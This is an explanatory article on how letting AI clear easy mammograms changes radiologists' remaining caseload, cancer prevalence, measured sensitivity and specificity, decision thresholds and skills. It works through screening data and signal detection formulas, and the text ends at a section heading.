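# How sending easy cases to AI changes experts' caseload, decision thresholds and skills

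## What changes for the expert when AI takes the easy cases

Breast cancer screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, and radiologists read the images (mammograms) for signs of cancer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of the images are normal. Radiologists therefore spend most of their screening hours reading normal images, and some countries have too few radiologists for the work. One proposed remedy is to have software first score every exam for the likelihood of cancer. Exams with low scores are reported as normal without a human looking at them, and radiologists read the rest.

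Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, simulated sending easy cases to AI. They took about 2,650 exams that 101 radiologists had already read for earlier studies, had a commercial AI system score each one from 1 to 10, and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the low-scoring exams. With the cut at 5, radiologists would have had about half as much to read, but the exams they skipped would have included 7% of the cancers. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a similar proposal for Norway's programme, which also rests on retrospective data. Software can clear chest X-rays in the same way, on average 42.3% of them across the publications in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

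Routing means deciding for each case whether the AI settles it alone or a human expert does. Routine cases are those the AI settles alone, and the remaining caseload consists of those that still reach the expert. The two groups differ in case mix, which covers the difficulty and type of cases and the share that are truly positive. A radiologist whose routine cases go to the AI therefore reads fewer images, with more cancers per hundred and fewer plainly normal breasts. Her accuracy figures, however, date from when she read everything.

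### The deferral rule

The deferral rule determines which cases the AI passes to the expert. In the mammography simulation, it was a cut-off on the AI's own score and did not depend on who would read the exams above the cut-off. Computer scientists have also developed rules that take the expert into account, using a method called "learning to defer" that goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017). The model is trained to estimate whether it or the human will make the smaller error on each case, and it passes the case on when the expert is more likely to be right.

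*Who Should Predict?* (2023) uses pneumonia on chest X-rays as its example, and invented numbers can show how the rule would work there. If the software has a 97% chance of being right about an image and the radiologist 95%, the software keeps it. If the chances are 70% and 85%, the image goes to the radiologist. If they are 60% and 55%, the software keeps the image even though it is hard, because the radiologist would do worse. Under a learned rule, "easy cases" is therefore shorthand for the cases the AI handles better than the expert, which will usually, but not always, be easy for both.

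The model outputs its own chance of being right, but the radiologist's chance has to be estimated from records. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the deferral rule on samples of the expert's past decisions. Most methods ultimately take the form described in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024). Each case gets a score for how likely the expert is to do better than the AI, and the operator sets a cut-off on that score so that a chosen share of cases stays with the AI. When a scheme starts, the only available records date from before it, when the expert read every case.

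That is harmless only if the expert reads the remaining cases the same way as before. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues "assumed invariance in human behavior" when they simulated the scheme. They reset every radiologist's score to the lowest value on the exams the AI had cleared and left all other scores unchanged. They acknowledged that radiologists might well find a larger share of cancers when cancer is more common among the exams they read.

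Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, find that most work on deferral assumes the expert's performance stays the same. They drop this assumption and let the rule follow the expert's recent record. But they mainly consider changes with outside causes, such as fatigue. They cite a mammography workshop at which the specificity of 197 radiologists (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. With routing, the rule itself can cause the change, because the cases it selects change the expert and make its estimate of her out of date. New records correct this only in part since, as Mou and colleagues note, the system can observe whether the expert is right only on the cases it defers, which leaves unknown how she would now do on the others.

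Experts may start to judge cases differently at once, before any skill has had time to fade. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment with a conservation task in which an AI deferred some of the classifications to people. Telling people that the AI had deferred changed their accuracy, and showing them what the AI would have predicted had a separate effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which clinicians judged written patient cases. The AI withheld the predictions most likely to mislead, and the clinicians were told that it was abstaining. This undid part of the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives. The clinicians still decided every case, so the set-up is further from real routing than the conservation task. Both experiments suggest that deferral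 itself can change how an expert judges a case.

### Accuracy in a table of 1,000 cases

Describing how an expert has changed requires a few measures. Suppose a radiologist reads the mammograms of 1,000 women and recalls some of the women for further tests.

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 66 | 924 | 990 |
| Total | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

The numbers are invented but realistic. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues put the cancer rate at about 10 per thousand women screened and the share of cancers that screening programmes detect at about 75%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reported that in one large test the average unaided radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the normal exams.

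**Prevalence**, or the base rate, is the share of cases in a caseload that are truly positive, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. **Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive cases that the expert calls positive, here 8 of 10, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of truly negative cases that she calls negative, here 924 of 990, or 93.3%.

Sensitivity and specificity both mix up how well the radiologist can tell cancer from healthy tissue with how readily she calls something cancer. Signal detection theory, psychology's standard account of such judgements, pulls the two apart. In this account each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer. Cancers give more on average than healthy breasts do, but both vary, and if one plots the evidence from each group as a bell curve, the two curves overlap. **Discriminability**, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves,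 measured in standard deviations, on the usual assumption that both curves are equally wide. The **decision threshold**, or criterion, is the amount of evidence that the reader needs before she calls a case positive. The table gives d′ directly:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a share p of the area to its left. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.933) = 1.50, d′ is about 2.3.

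If the radiologist lowers her threshold until she finds nine of the ten cancers, with d′ unchanged, the same formula gives about 143 recalls of healthy women instead of 66. She finds the ninth cancer but also raises 77 more false alarms, and she is no better at reading mammograms than before.

### Four things that can happen

Suppose next that the software clears 500 of the 1,000 women. Of these, 499 have no cancer, though the radiologist would have recalled 26 of them. The remaining woman has a cancer that the radiologist would have missed. The radiologist reads the other 500 exams and makes the same calls she would have made before. Her specificity falls from 93.3% to 91.9% (451 of 491) and her sensitivity rises from 80% to 89% (8 of 9). Even d′, when recalculated, rises from 2.3 to 2.6, because one cancer she would have missed is no longer among the exams she reads.

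This is a **composition effect**, a change in measured accuracy that comes only from a changed case mix, with the expert unchanged. Both halves of the example occur in real data. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that, in a cancer-enriched sample from the country's screening programme, exams with AI scores of 1 to 5 made up 54% of the total but only 38.7% of the radiologists' false positives, so removing those exams makes false positives more frequent among the rest. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues show a mammogram with a cancer and a low AI score that all six radiologists who read it failed to recall. A composition effect calls for correcting the comparison, not the expert. This can be done by calculating what an unchanged expert would score on the new caseload, or by testing the expert on a reference set, a fixed set of cases with known answers.

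The second possibility is that her **threshold moves**. In the example, cancers go from 1% of what she reads to 1.8%. Observers tend to miss more positives when positives are rare and raise more false alarms when they are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it would probably lead her to recall more readily than before. Whether that is bad depends on the scheme. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest deliberately lowering the threshold to compensate for the cancers that the software has cleared. If the shift is unwelcome, the radiologist needs to know the new prevalence and how her calls turned out. She doesn't need more practice at telling cancers from harmless lesions if her discriminability is intact.

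She may also **lose skill on routine cases** through lack of practice, which is called skill decay. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how routing could cause this. AI takes over the routine work, people step in only for complex edge cases and system failures, and they then lack the feel for the situation that routine work used to give them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. The loss of routine skill matters whenever the expert has to take over because the AI is down, withdrawn, or wrong about something it normally settles. Her skill on hard cases is also at risk if it depends on regular practice with normal ones.

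In the economic model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the more reliable the AI is, the less often people need the human skill that serves as the fallback, and the less often they practise it. Routing also sends the same kind of case to the machine every time. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises a separate concern about this, that people may lose one narrow skill because it is always the first to be handed over, and offers no sure way to prevent it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, proposes giving people back the practice that the AI displaced. It also counts this loss as the easiest kind to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But this works only if someone keeps assessing them, since a radiologist who has stopped reading low-score mammograms leaves no record of how well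 she reads them.

Lastly, she may **gain skill on hard cases**, since she now spends her whole day on them. The model in *Managing the Human Fallback* assumes something similar, that workers learn from doing the job themselves when the AI cannot be relied on, but this is not a measured result. If the gain is real, the deferral rule needs correcting rather than the expert, because it relies on an outdated estimate of her skill and leaves the AI with cases it should now pass to her.

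All four can happen together and partly hide one another. A fall in specificity may come from the case mix, a lower threshold or lost skill, and a manager who mistakes the cause will do some damage. Retraining a radiologist who has not changed wastes her time. If a radiologist has lost skill and is told to recall more readily, she will find some of the cancers she was missing, but with more false alarms for each one than the 77 in the example.

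### Routing and assistance

Under routing, the expert never sees the cases that the AI settles. Under assistance, she sees every case and has the AI's advice beside it. Real workflows often fall somewhere between. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* sorts them by name, and the names are useful for telling how close a study comes to routing:

- In gatekeeper triage, the AI dismisses low-risk exams and radiologists read the rest. This is routing.
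- In decision referral, the AI clears normal exams and also advises on those it passes on, so the radiologist works with routing and assistance at once.
- In risk allocation, the AI helps to decide how many radiologists read an exam. The Swedish MASAI trial worked this way. Its readers had 44% less screen-reading to do, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported, but at least one of them still read every exam.
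- With a concurrent overlay, the radiologist reads everything with the AI's marks on the image, which is assistance.

A study can also resemble routing without taking the easy cases away from experts. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged some exams as normal, but radiologists still read them, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 on the others. The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams, but the radiologists never worked under those conditions.

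One argument for routing is that assistance often disappoints. People rely on the AI when it is wrong, and *Who Should Predict?* cites earlier findings that a person and an AI working together rarely beat the better of the two working alone. Yet much of the evidence on how AI affects experts comes from studies of assistance, including the most discussed field study of skill loss, a contested one on colonoscopy that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews. These studies are an imperfect guide to routing. An assisted expert sees the same mix of cases as before, so they cannot show how her decision threshold responds to a change in prevalence. They could also understate or overstate the skill loss from routing. Routing removes all contact with routine cases, while an assisted expert still sees them, which suggests a larger loss. But an expert who receives only the harder cases may still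 judge them without advice, and so keep practising a skill that an assisted expert may stop using.

Anyone designing or judging a scheme first needs to work out which cases will remain for the expert. This takes only arithmetic, and without it nobody can tell whether results changed because the mix of cases changed or because the expert did. They can then use the new prevalence to predict where the expert's threshold will move, and they need to check that prediction against how professionals have behaved when prevalence changed in their own work. Skill loss comes next because the evidence is thinner and takes more weighing. They will then have enough information to set a routing rule that allows for changes in the expert. Once the rule is in force, the experts need testing again, and some will need help to keep their thresholds and skills where they should be.

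## Calculating the caseload that remains

The calculation starts from past cases with known answers, which the AI scores after the fact. Someone then counts how the scores fall among the positives and, separately, among the negatives. A cut-off divides each of these groups, so that some positives and some negatives go to the AI and the rest to the expert. Adding up the expert's share gives the volume of her remaining caseload, and

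prevalence in the remaining caseload = remaining positives ÷ (remaining positives + remaining negatives)

The same calculation for cases on the AI's side of the cut-off gives the prevalence among the routine cases. Measuring the difficulty of the cases on each side also requires counting how often experts used to get them wrong.

### The Norwegian screening data

BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each exam independently. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) simulated what would have happened if a commercial AI system had cleared the exams it scored low. The system scored 99,489 of the program's exams from 1 to 10. Radiologists had already read all of them, and nobody worked with the smaller caseload. The counts below are from the study, and the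 prevalences are calculated from them.

| | Exams | Screen-detected cancers | Prevalence | Interval cancers | Prevalence with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 99,489 | 688 | 0.69% | 195 | 0.89% |
| Cleared, scores 1–5 | 55,150 | 15 | 0.027% | 44 | 0.11% |
| Remaining, scores 6–10 | 44,339 | 673 | 1.52% | 151 | 1.86% |
| Cleared, scores 1–7 | 70,447 | 21 | 0.030% | 64 | 0.12% |
| Remaining, scores 8–10 | 29,042 | 667 | 2.30% | 131 | 2.75% |

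If the AI clears exams with scores of 1 to 5, it removes 55,150 exams from the caseload, including 15 of the 688 cancers that the radiologists had found. About one in 3,700 of the cleared exams has such a cancer, while prevalence in the remaining caseload rises from 0.69% to 1.52%. If the AI clears scores of 1 to 7, that prevalence rises to 2.30%.

A quick way to check such figures is to multiply the old prevalence by the share of positives that remain, then divide by the share of all cases that remain. For the first cut-off, this gives a new prevalence of 0.692% × 97.8 ÷ 44.6, or 1.52%. Halving the caseload therefore roughly doubles the prevalence, as long as the AI takes very few positives.

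The first prevalence column, like Bergan and colleagues' scenarios, leaves out interval cancers, which are diagnosed within two years of a screening that found no cancer. Counting them raises the prevalence among the cleared exams about fourfold, from 0.027% to 0.11%. Neither figure is quite right for judging the AI, because some interval cancers were not yet visible on the mammogram and others were visible but the radiologists missed them. Whether interval cancers are counted also affects comparisons between programmes. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, prevalence was 0.64–0.71% where researchers counted only screen-detected cancers and 0.71–1.22% where they added interval cancers.

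Cancers in cleared exams are also screen-detected only if somebody reads those exams. In the German programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 45 of the 262,055 exams that the AI tagged as normal (0.017%) led to a confirmed cancer diagnosis, because radiologists still read them. If radiologists had not read those exams, the same cancers would have been found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

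### Moving the figures to another place

Positives and negatives need separate counts because research samples often contain a far higher share of positives than real caseloads do. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) tested a different AI product on exams from a screening programme in Istanbul. The AI gave its lowest scores to 39.4% of the 4,893 exams without cancer and to 5 of the 105 with cancer. If it cleared those exams, 3.3% of the exams left in the sample would be cancers. That figure would be too high for the programme itself, where cancers made up only 0.57% of exams, compared with 2.1% of the sample.

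The researchers therefore resampled the exams without cancer until the rates matched, which gave 18,421 exams. The AI left the radiologist 11,245 of them, including 100 of the 105 cancers, so the prevalence was 0.89%. The same prevalence can be calculated without a simulation by taking 60.6% of the 18,316 exams without cancer, which is about 11,100, and adding the 100 cancers. A radiologist told to expect 3.3% would have expected nearly four times as many cancers as there were. Seker and colleagues also credit a single radiologist with finding all 100 of the cancers passed on to her, although the programme's radiologists had originally found only 68 of the 105. The calculation gives the number of cancers that reach the expert, but not how many she finds.

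The trade-off between reading saved and cancers lost varies considerably between studies. The cut-off that lost 7% of the cancers in the simulation by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues saved 47% of the reading, and a more cautious one lost 1% and saved 17%. On the Norwegian exams, the AI lost 2.2% of the screen-detected cancers and saved 55% of the reading. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from another 122,969 Norwegian exams, where halving the reading lost 17 of 752 cancers (2.3%). *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) reports a much worse result from the Swedish city of Malmö, where the AI would have cleared 53% of 9,581 exams and lost 7 of the 68 cancers (10.3%, with a confidence interval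 from 3% to 18%).

Differences in the cancers may explain part of the gap. About half of the exams that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used came from ordinary clinical practice, and doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound, so these may barely have shown on the mammogram. That does not explain the result in Malmö, where a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven cancers clearly visible. The software version is a likelier explanation there. All four studies used the same product, but the two Norwegian ones used a later version. However, none of the four studies ran both versions on the same exams, and seven cancers is a small sample.

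The figures differ between places even within one national programme using one version of the AI software. Bergan and colleagues report that 94.8% of the screen-detected cancers in Stavanger had the top score of 10, against 85.6% in Bergen. If the AI had cleared every exam scoring below 10, it would have cleared 5% of these cancers in Stavanger and 14% in Bergen. A hospital that plans to route cases by score therefore has to count the scores on its own past exams, with the software version it will use.

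### When prevalence falls or stays level

Prevalence rises in these examples because all or nearly all the cases the AI takes are negative. In other fields, software often settles the obvious positives instead. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 posts on a website break the rules, a prevalence of 5%. Software deletes 400 of them because they are copies of material that moderators have already banned. The moderators get the other 9,600 posts, of which 100 break the rules, so prevalence falls to about 1%. If the software also approves 7,600 plainly harmless posts, the moderators are left with 2,000 posts and the same 100 violations. Prevalence is back at 5%, but the moderators no longer see the copies or the plainly harmless posts, and they get only the violations that the software cannot recognise.

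Mammography software can also pick out both normal and suspicious exams, leaving the rest to radiologists. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that uses a separate score for each task. The paper reports how many cancers fell in each group at several cut-offs, which is enough to calculate the caseloads below if we assume that no exam was in both groups.

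| Exams the AI settles | Exams left | Screen-detected cancers left | Prevalence | Sensitivity of the original readings on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,017,000 | 5,977 | 0.59% | 77% |
| Lowest 70% | 305,000 | 5,870 | 1.92% | 83% |
| Top 3% | 987,000 | 1,106 | 0.11% | 43% |
| Lowest 70% and top 3% | 275,000 | 999 | 0.36% | 54% |
| Lowest 70% and top 1% | 295,000 | 2,075 | 0.70% | 67% |

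If the AI clears the lowest 70% of cases, the prevalence among those left for experts more than triples. If it settles the top 3% instead, prevalence falls to a fifth of its original level. Doing both lowers prevalence by more than a third, while clearing the lowest 70% and settling only the top 1% keeps it close to the original level. Within limits, an operator can therefore choose the prevalence experts see by moving the two cut-offs.

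Exams with the highest AI scores are harder to hand over than those with the lowest, because the AI would have to recall women without a radiologist's judgment. About 84% of the exams in the top 3% had no screen-detected cancer. The radiologists' own recalls were only slightly more accurate, since about 82% of them found no cancer. Hovda and colleagues also considered a milder option, sending the top 1% to the meeting where radiologists already discuss doubtful exams. If those exams skipped the first reading, cancer prevalence would fall for the first readers and rise at the meeting. The remaining caseload therefore has to be calculated separately for each stage at which experts make decisions.

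### How difficulty and type change

Past records offer several signs of difficulty, such as how often two experts disagreed, though no single number captures it. In the enriched sample of *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the two radiologists had disagreed about whether to flag 30% of the screen-detected cancers with AI scores below 10, compared with 22% of those with a score of 10. So the cancers that the AI rated lower were also somewhat harder for people.

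The mix of cancer-free exams also changes. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues found that the cut-off that removed 47% of screening exams removed only 27% of exams with benign lesions. It removes many plainly normal exams but leaves the radiologist with most of the harmless lumps and calcifications that can be mistaken for cancer.

Reading time is a third sign, and it also matters for staffing. The German radiologists read exams tagged as normal faster than other exams, so removing these exams, 57% of the total, would save only about 43% of the reading time. Higher recall rates could also cancel the savings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that halving the screen-reading in Norway, by letting AI replace one of the two readers, would save 3.3 person-years of work a year. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6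 person-years, because each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time.

A deferral rule can also change the types of case that reach the expert, and the overall prevalence may not show this change. Bergan and colleagues simulated rules that combined the AI score with breast density. Dense tissue can mask a tumour on a mammogram, which makes these exams harder to read. Under one rule, the AI would clear every exam of dense breasts that scored below 10, and radiologists would read all the others. This would remove 27% of the exams but raise prevalence only from 0.69% to 0.92%.

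Exams of dense breasts fall from 30% of the radiologists' caseload to under 5%, and 6.3% of those that remain are cancers. Prevalence among the other exams is unchanged at 0.65%, so cancer is nearly ten times as common in the remaining exams of dense breasts. A radiologist in this scheme would hardly ever see a normal dense breast that was easy for the AI. These differences are a reason to do the calculation for each important type of case as well as for the whole caseload.

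### The composition effect

The counts also show how much an expert's measured accuracy will change even if she works exactly as before. In an invented example, radiologists correctly clear 99% of the negatives with AI scores of 1 to 5 and 90% of those with higher scores. The negatives are all the exams in the Norwegian data without a screen-detected cancer.

| AI score | Negatives | False alarms | Specificity |
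|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 55,135 | 551 | 99% |
| 6–10 | 43,666 | 4,367 | 90% |
| All | 98,801 | 4,918 | 95% |

Before routing, the radiologists' specificity is 95%. Once the AI clears exams with scores 1 to 5, only the second row is left and specificity falls to 90%. The radiologists' decisions on the remaining exams are unchanged, and 551 fewer healthy women get a false alarm. But among the healthy women whose exams they still read, the share wrongly recalled doubles from 5% to 10%.

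Real differences between low and high scores are smaller, at least where radiologists recall few women. The Malmö exams with scores of 1 to 5 included 52 of the 187 false positives. Based on the counts from Lång and colleagues, specificity was 99.0% on the low scores and 97.0% on the high ones, so routing would lower measured specificity from 98.0% to 97.0%. For the exams that Larsen and colleagues studied, it would fall from 97.4% to about 95.9%. In both cases, false alarms per hundred negatives would rise by half or more.

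The choice of denominator can hide the effect of removing easy cases or make it look like a fault in the radiologists' reading. Larsen and colleagues estimate that recall would fall from 3.2% to 2.6% if the AI cleared scores 1 to 5. They divide by all the women screened, which is the right denominator for the programme. Recall rises to about 5.2% if it is divided by only the exams that radiologists would still read. A manager who tracks each radiologist's recalls per exam read would therefore see an increase of nearly two thirds on the day the scheme starts, even if no radiologist reads exams differently.

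The radiologists' measured sensitivity on the remaining cases can rise or fall. The last column of the table for the two-ended system counts interval cancers as misses, as Hovda and colleagues do, which gives the original double reading a sensitivity of 76.7%. If the AI clears the lowest-scoring 70% of exams, sensitivity on the rest rises to 83%, because the AI removes 35% of the interval cancers but only 2% of the cancers that the radiologists had found. If the AI also settles the top 3%, it removes most of the cancers that were easy to see, and sensitivity falls to 54%. These figures overstate the radiologists' misses, since some interval cancers could not be seen at screening, but the readings are the same throughout, so the fall of more than twenty points comes entirely from the change in which cancers remain.

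Clearing the lowest 70% has the opposite effect on the programme as a whole. Hovda and colleagues estimate that its sensitivity would fall from 76.7% to 75.3%, because the 107 cancers that the AI cleared would count as misses. Reporting only the radiologists' figures or only the programme's would be misleading, since the radiologists' figures improve while the programme finds slightly fewer cancers.

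Medical researchers have long called this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias. A diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the range of patients in the study. A blood test may detect most advanced bowel cancers but few early ones, so it does well in a hospital ward and badly in a screening programme. It will also raise fewer false alarms among healthy volunteers than among people with some other bowel disease. Under routing, a radiologist's sensitivity and specificity likewise depend on which patients the AI sends her.

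Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence, as textbooks often teach, provided that the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same among the positives and among the negatives. If the AI cleared half of the healthy women at random, prevalence would roughly double, and a radiologist who read the same way as before would keep her old specificity. Routing removes the easy half, so the remaining cases are harder as well as more often positive. Her response to the new prevalence is a further change, separate from this composition effect.

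To separate the two, an operator can calculate in advance the specificity and sensitivity an unchanged expert would have on the new caseload. For specificity, the operator finds the share of negatives she used to clear at each AI score, then averages these shares, weighting each by the number of negatives with that score in the new caseload. The same calculation on the positives gives her expected sensitivity. In the data of Larsen and colleagues, the expected specificity after routing is 95.9%. If the observed figure were 94%, about two points would need explaining, whereas a comparison with the old 97.4% would suggest more than three. The expected figures depend on the quality of the records, and those for sensitivity can be based on very few cases, like the seven low-scoring cancers in Malmö. They also apply to only one version of the software. An update can move cases across the cut-off,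 so the operator has to repeat the calculation before installing it.

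## Predicting how decision thresholds will move

The expected sensitivity and specificity apply only if a radiologist keeps reading exactly as she did before. If cancer becomes more common among her exams, she may start to recall women on less evidence, and her results will then differ from the expected ones. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people respond to changes in prevalence, first by asking observers to notice faint signals during a long watch, and later by asking people to find a target in pictures. Most of the participants were not professionals. The experimenters usually isolated the response to prevalence by changing how often the target appeared while keeping the pictures equally hard, whereas routing easy cases to AI changes both prevalence and difficulty.

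### Rare targets and common targets

Much of the modern research goes back to *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which 12 people searched artificial images of baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were negligible. One explanation was that people who repeatedly and correctly answer "no" begin to give up each search sooner, and so overlook the target when it appears. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) reports that people miss 30–40% of targets that appear on 1–2% of trials. As its title indicates, separating the search in space or time did not solve the problem.

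A scheme that clears normal mammograms has the opposite effect, making targets more common among the images the radiologist reads. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) put a target in 98% of simulated baggage images. They wanted to know whether people miss rare targets simply because they answer too quickly. If frequent "no" answers become fast and careless, frequent "yes" answers should too. But at 98% prevalence, people gave "yes" answers no faster than usual. They took much longer over the rare "no" answers, missed very few targets and raised many more false alarms.

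In a second experiment, Wolfe and Van Wert changed prevalence gradually over 1,000 trials, from targets on every trial to targets on none and back again. The observers' thresholds moved a long way within this single session, following prevalence, and so did the time they took to decide that an image contained no target. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change with prevalence, nor did the time they took to find a target that was there. This suggests that when easy cases are routed to AI, experts' thresholds could shift within the first few reading sessions, long before any skill has faded.

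Both experiments changed prevalence far more than routing usually does. The Norwegian cut-off raised prevalence from 0.69% to 1.52%, and we can't use a comparison of 50% with 98% to estimate how far that change would move decision thresholds.

### Judging an item and deciding to stop

Wolfe and Van Wert explained their results with two thresholds that prevalence moves separately. A radiologist reading a mammogram judges whether one spot after another could be a cancer, until she decides that she has looked enough. The first threshold is the amount of evidence she needs before she accepts a spot as suspicious. The second, the quitting threshold, is how long she searches without finding anything before she clears the exam. When cancers are rare, she demands more evidence of each spot and stops searching sooner than when they are common. Wolfe and Van Wert point out that a model in which prevalence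 moves only a single overall threshold does not fit the search times.

When a radiologist changes how much evidence she needs to flag a spot, her misses rise as her false alarms fall, or the reverse. Stopping her search too soon adds misses without sparing many healthy women a recall, so it can look like a loss of discriminability when d′ is calculated from her final answers. Anyone who finds that a radiologist's d′ has dropped should therefore check her reading times before concluding that she has lost skill.

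The quitting threshold also depends on how hard the targets are to find. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports experiments that tracked people's eyes and inserted the target into the display while they were searching. When the target appeared early, people also gave up sooner on displays that had none. In one condition, they answered "no" more than three seconds sooner than without the manipulation, a reduction of 25%. If the AI handles the most obvious cancers, the remaining ones will take longer to find, which should lengthen the radiologist's searches. The lower prevalence should shorten them. No experiment has yet measured which effect is larger under routing.

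A rival explanation is that people sometimes infer that a target is present without seeing it. In *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013), participants could report a target by clicking on it or, if they had not seen it, by pressing a general "present" button. Clicking earned extra points, so anyone who had seen the target had a reason to click. People still pressed the button, and did so more often when the search was difficult and when targets were common. They apparently reasoned that a target was probably there. Such guesses would explain some of the false alarms at very high prevalence without any change in how people judged each item.

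Such guesses can be sensible. *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search* (Manavalan, Lee and Vilares, 2026) applies Bayesian decision theory, which combines what a person expects with what she can see, to searches of partly hidden displays. Lee and Vilares report an experiment of this kind in which 56 people saw none, 30% or 60% of a display and had to decide whether it contained a target. The participants' answers reflected both how common targets were and how much of the display was visible, roughly as the theory predicts.

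Guessing also seems to depend on having to give an answer for every case. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes a task without separate trials, in which people watched for targets, and the researchers found no effect of target rate on false alarms. They suggest that people have little reason to guess about a display they are never asked about. A radiologist has to give an answer for every exam, but at 1.52% prevalence a blind guess of "cancer" would be wrong more than 98 times in 100, so guessing is unlikely to explain extra recalls in screening. Guessing could matter in content moderation, where most posts left for human reviewers may break the rules.

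### The ideal threshold

A good decision-maker would move the threshold to some extent. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold if the evidence from healthy breasts and the evidence from cancers form two bell curves of equal width. If we measure evidence in standard deviations and set the average for healthy breasts at 0, the average for cancers is d′.

An exam that gives evidence x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to arise from a cancer as from a healthy breast. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds of cancer before anyone looks, p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence, gives the odds that this particular exam shows a cancer. Recall is the better choice when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. In other words, the likelihood ratio has to be greater than

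β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Setting the likelihood ratio equal to β and taking logarithms gives the ideal threshold:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Suppose that d′ is 2.5 and that missing a cancer is as bad as 30 false alarms. At the original Norwegian prevalence of 0.69%, there are about 144 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so β is 144/30, or 4.8. The ideal threshold is 1.25 + 0.63 = 1.88. That leaves 73% of the cancer curve and 3% of the healthy curve above the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for three of the remaining caseloads from the screening data. Prevalence is lowest in the scheme where the AI settles only the most suspicious 3% of exams.

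| Remaining caseload | Prevalence | β | Ideal threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI settles the top 3% | 0.11% | 30.3 | 2.61 | 45% | 0.4% |
| All exams, no routing | 0.69% | 4.8 | 1.88 | 73% | 3% |
| AI clears scores 1–5 | 1.52% | 2.2 | 1.56 | 83% | 6% |
| AI clears scores 1–7 | 2.30% | 1.4 | 1.39 | 87% | 8% |

When prevalence rises from 0.69% to 1.52%, the ideal reader lowers her threshold, so she finds 83% of the cancers instead of 73% and recalls 6% of healthy women instead of 3%. On the Norwegian exams with scores of 6 to 10, the lower threshold would find about 63 more cancers and cause about 1,280 more false alarms, or about 20 for each additional cancer. That is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed cancer as bad as 30 false alarms, but a manager who saw only that the false-alarm rate had doubled might tell her to be more careful.

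The size of the shift does not depend on that judgement about costs. Changing the cost ratio moves the thresholds before and after the shift by the same amount, so the distance between them is still the change in the logarithm of the odds divided by d′, which here is 0.80/2.5, or 0.32 standard deviations. An operator can predict the direction and rough size of the ideal shift before anyone has agreed how many false alarms are acceptable to detect one more cancer. The formula also implies that a reader with a lower d′ should move further, because her evidence is weaker and prevalence should therefore influence her decision more.

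The top row of the table shows the danger of removing positive cases from a reader's caseload. If obvious cancers go to the AI and nothing else changes, even an ideal reader who weighs misses and false alarms this way would miss more than half of the remaining cancers. Her threshold would be right for that caseload, since detecting more cancers would cause too many false alarms, but an operator might reasonably decide not to assign it.

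### Harder negatives and the size of the right shift

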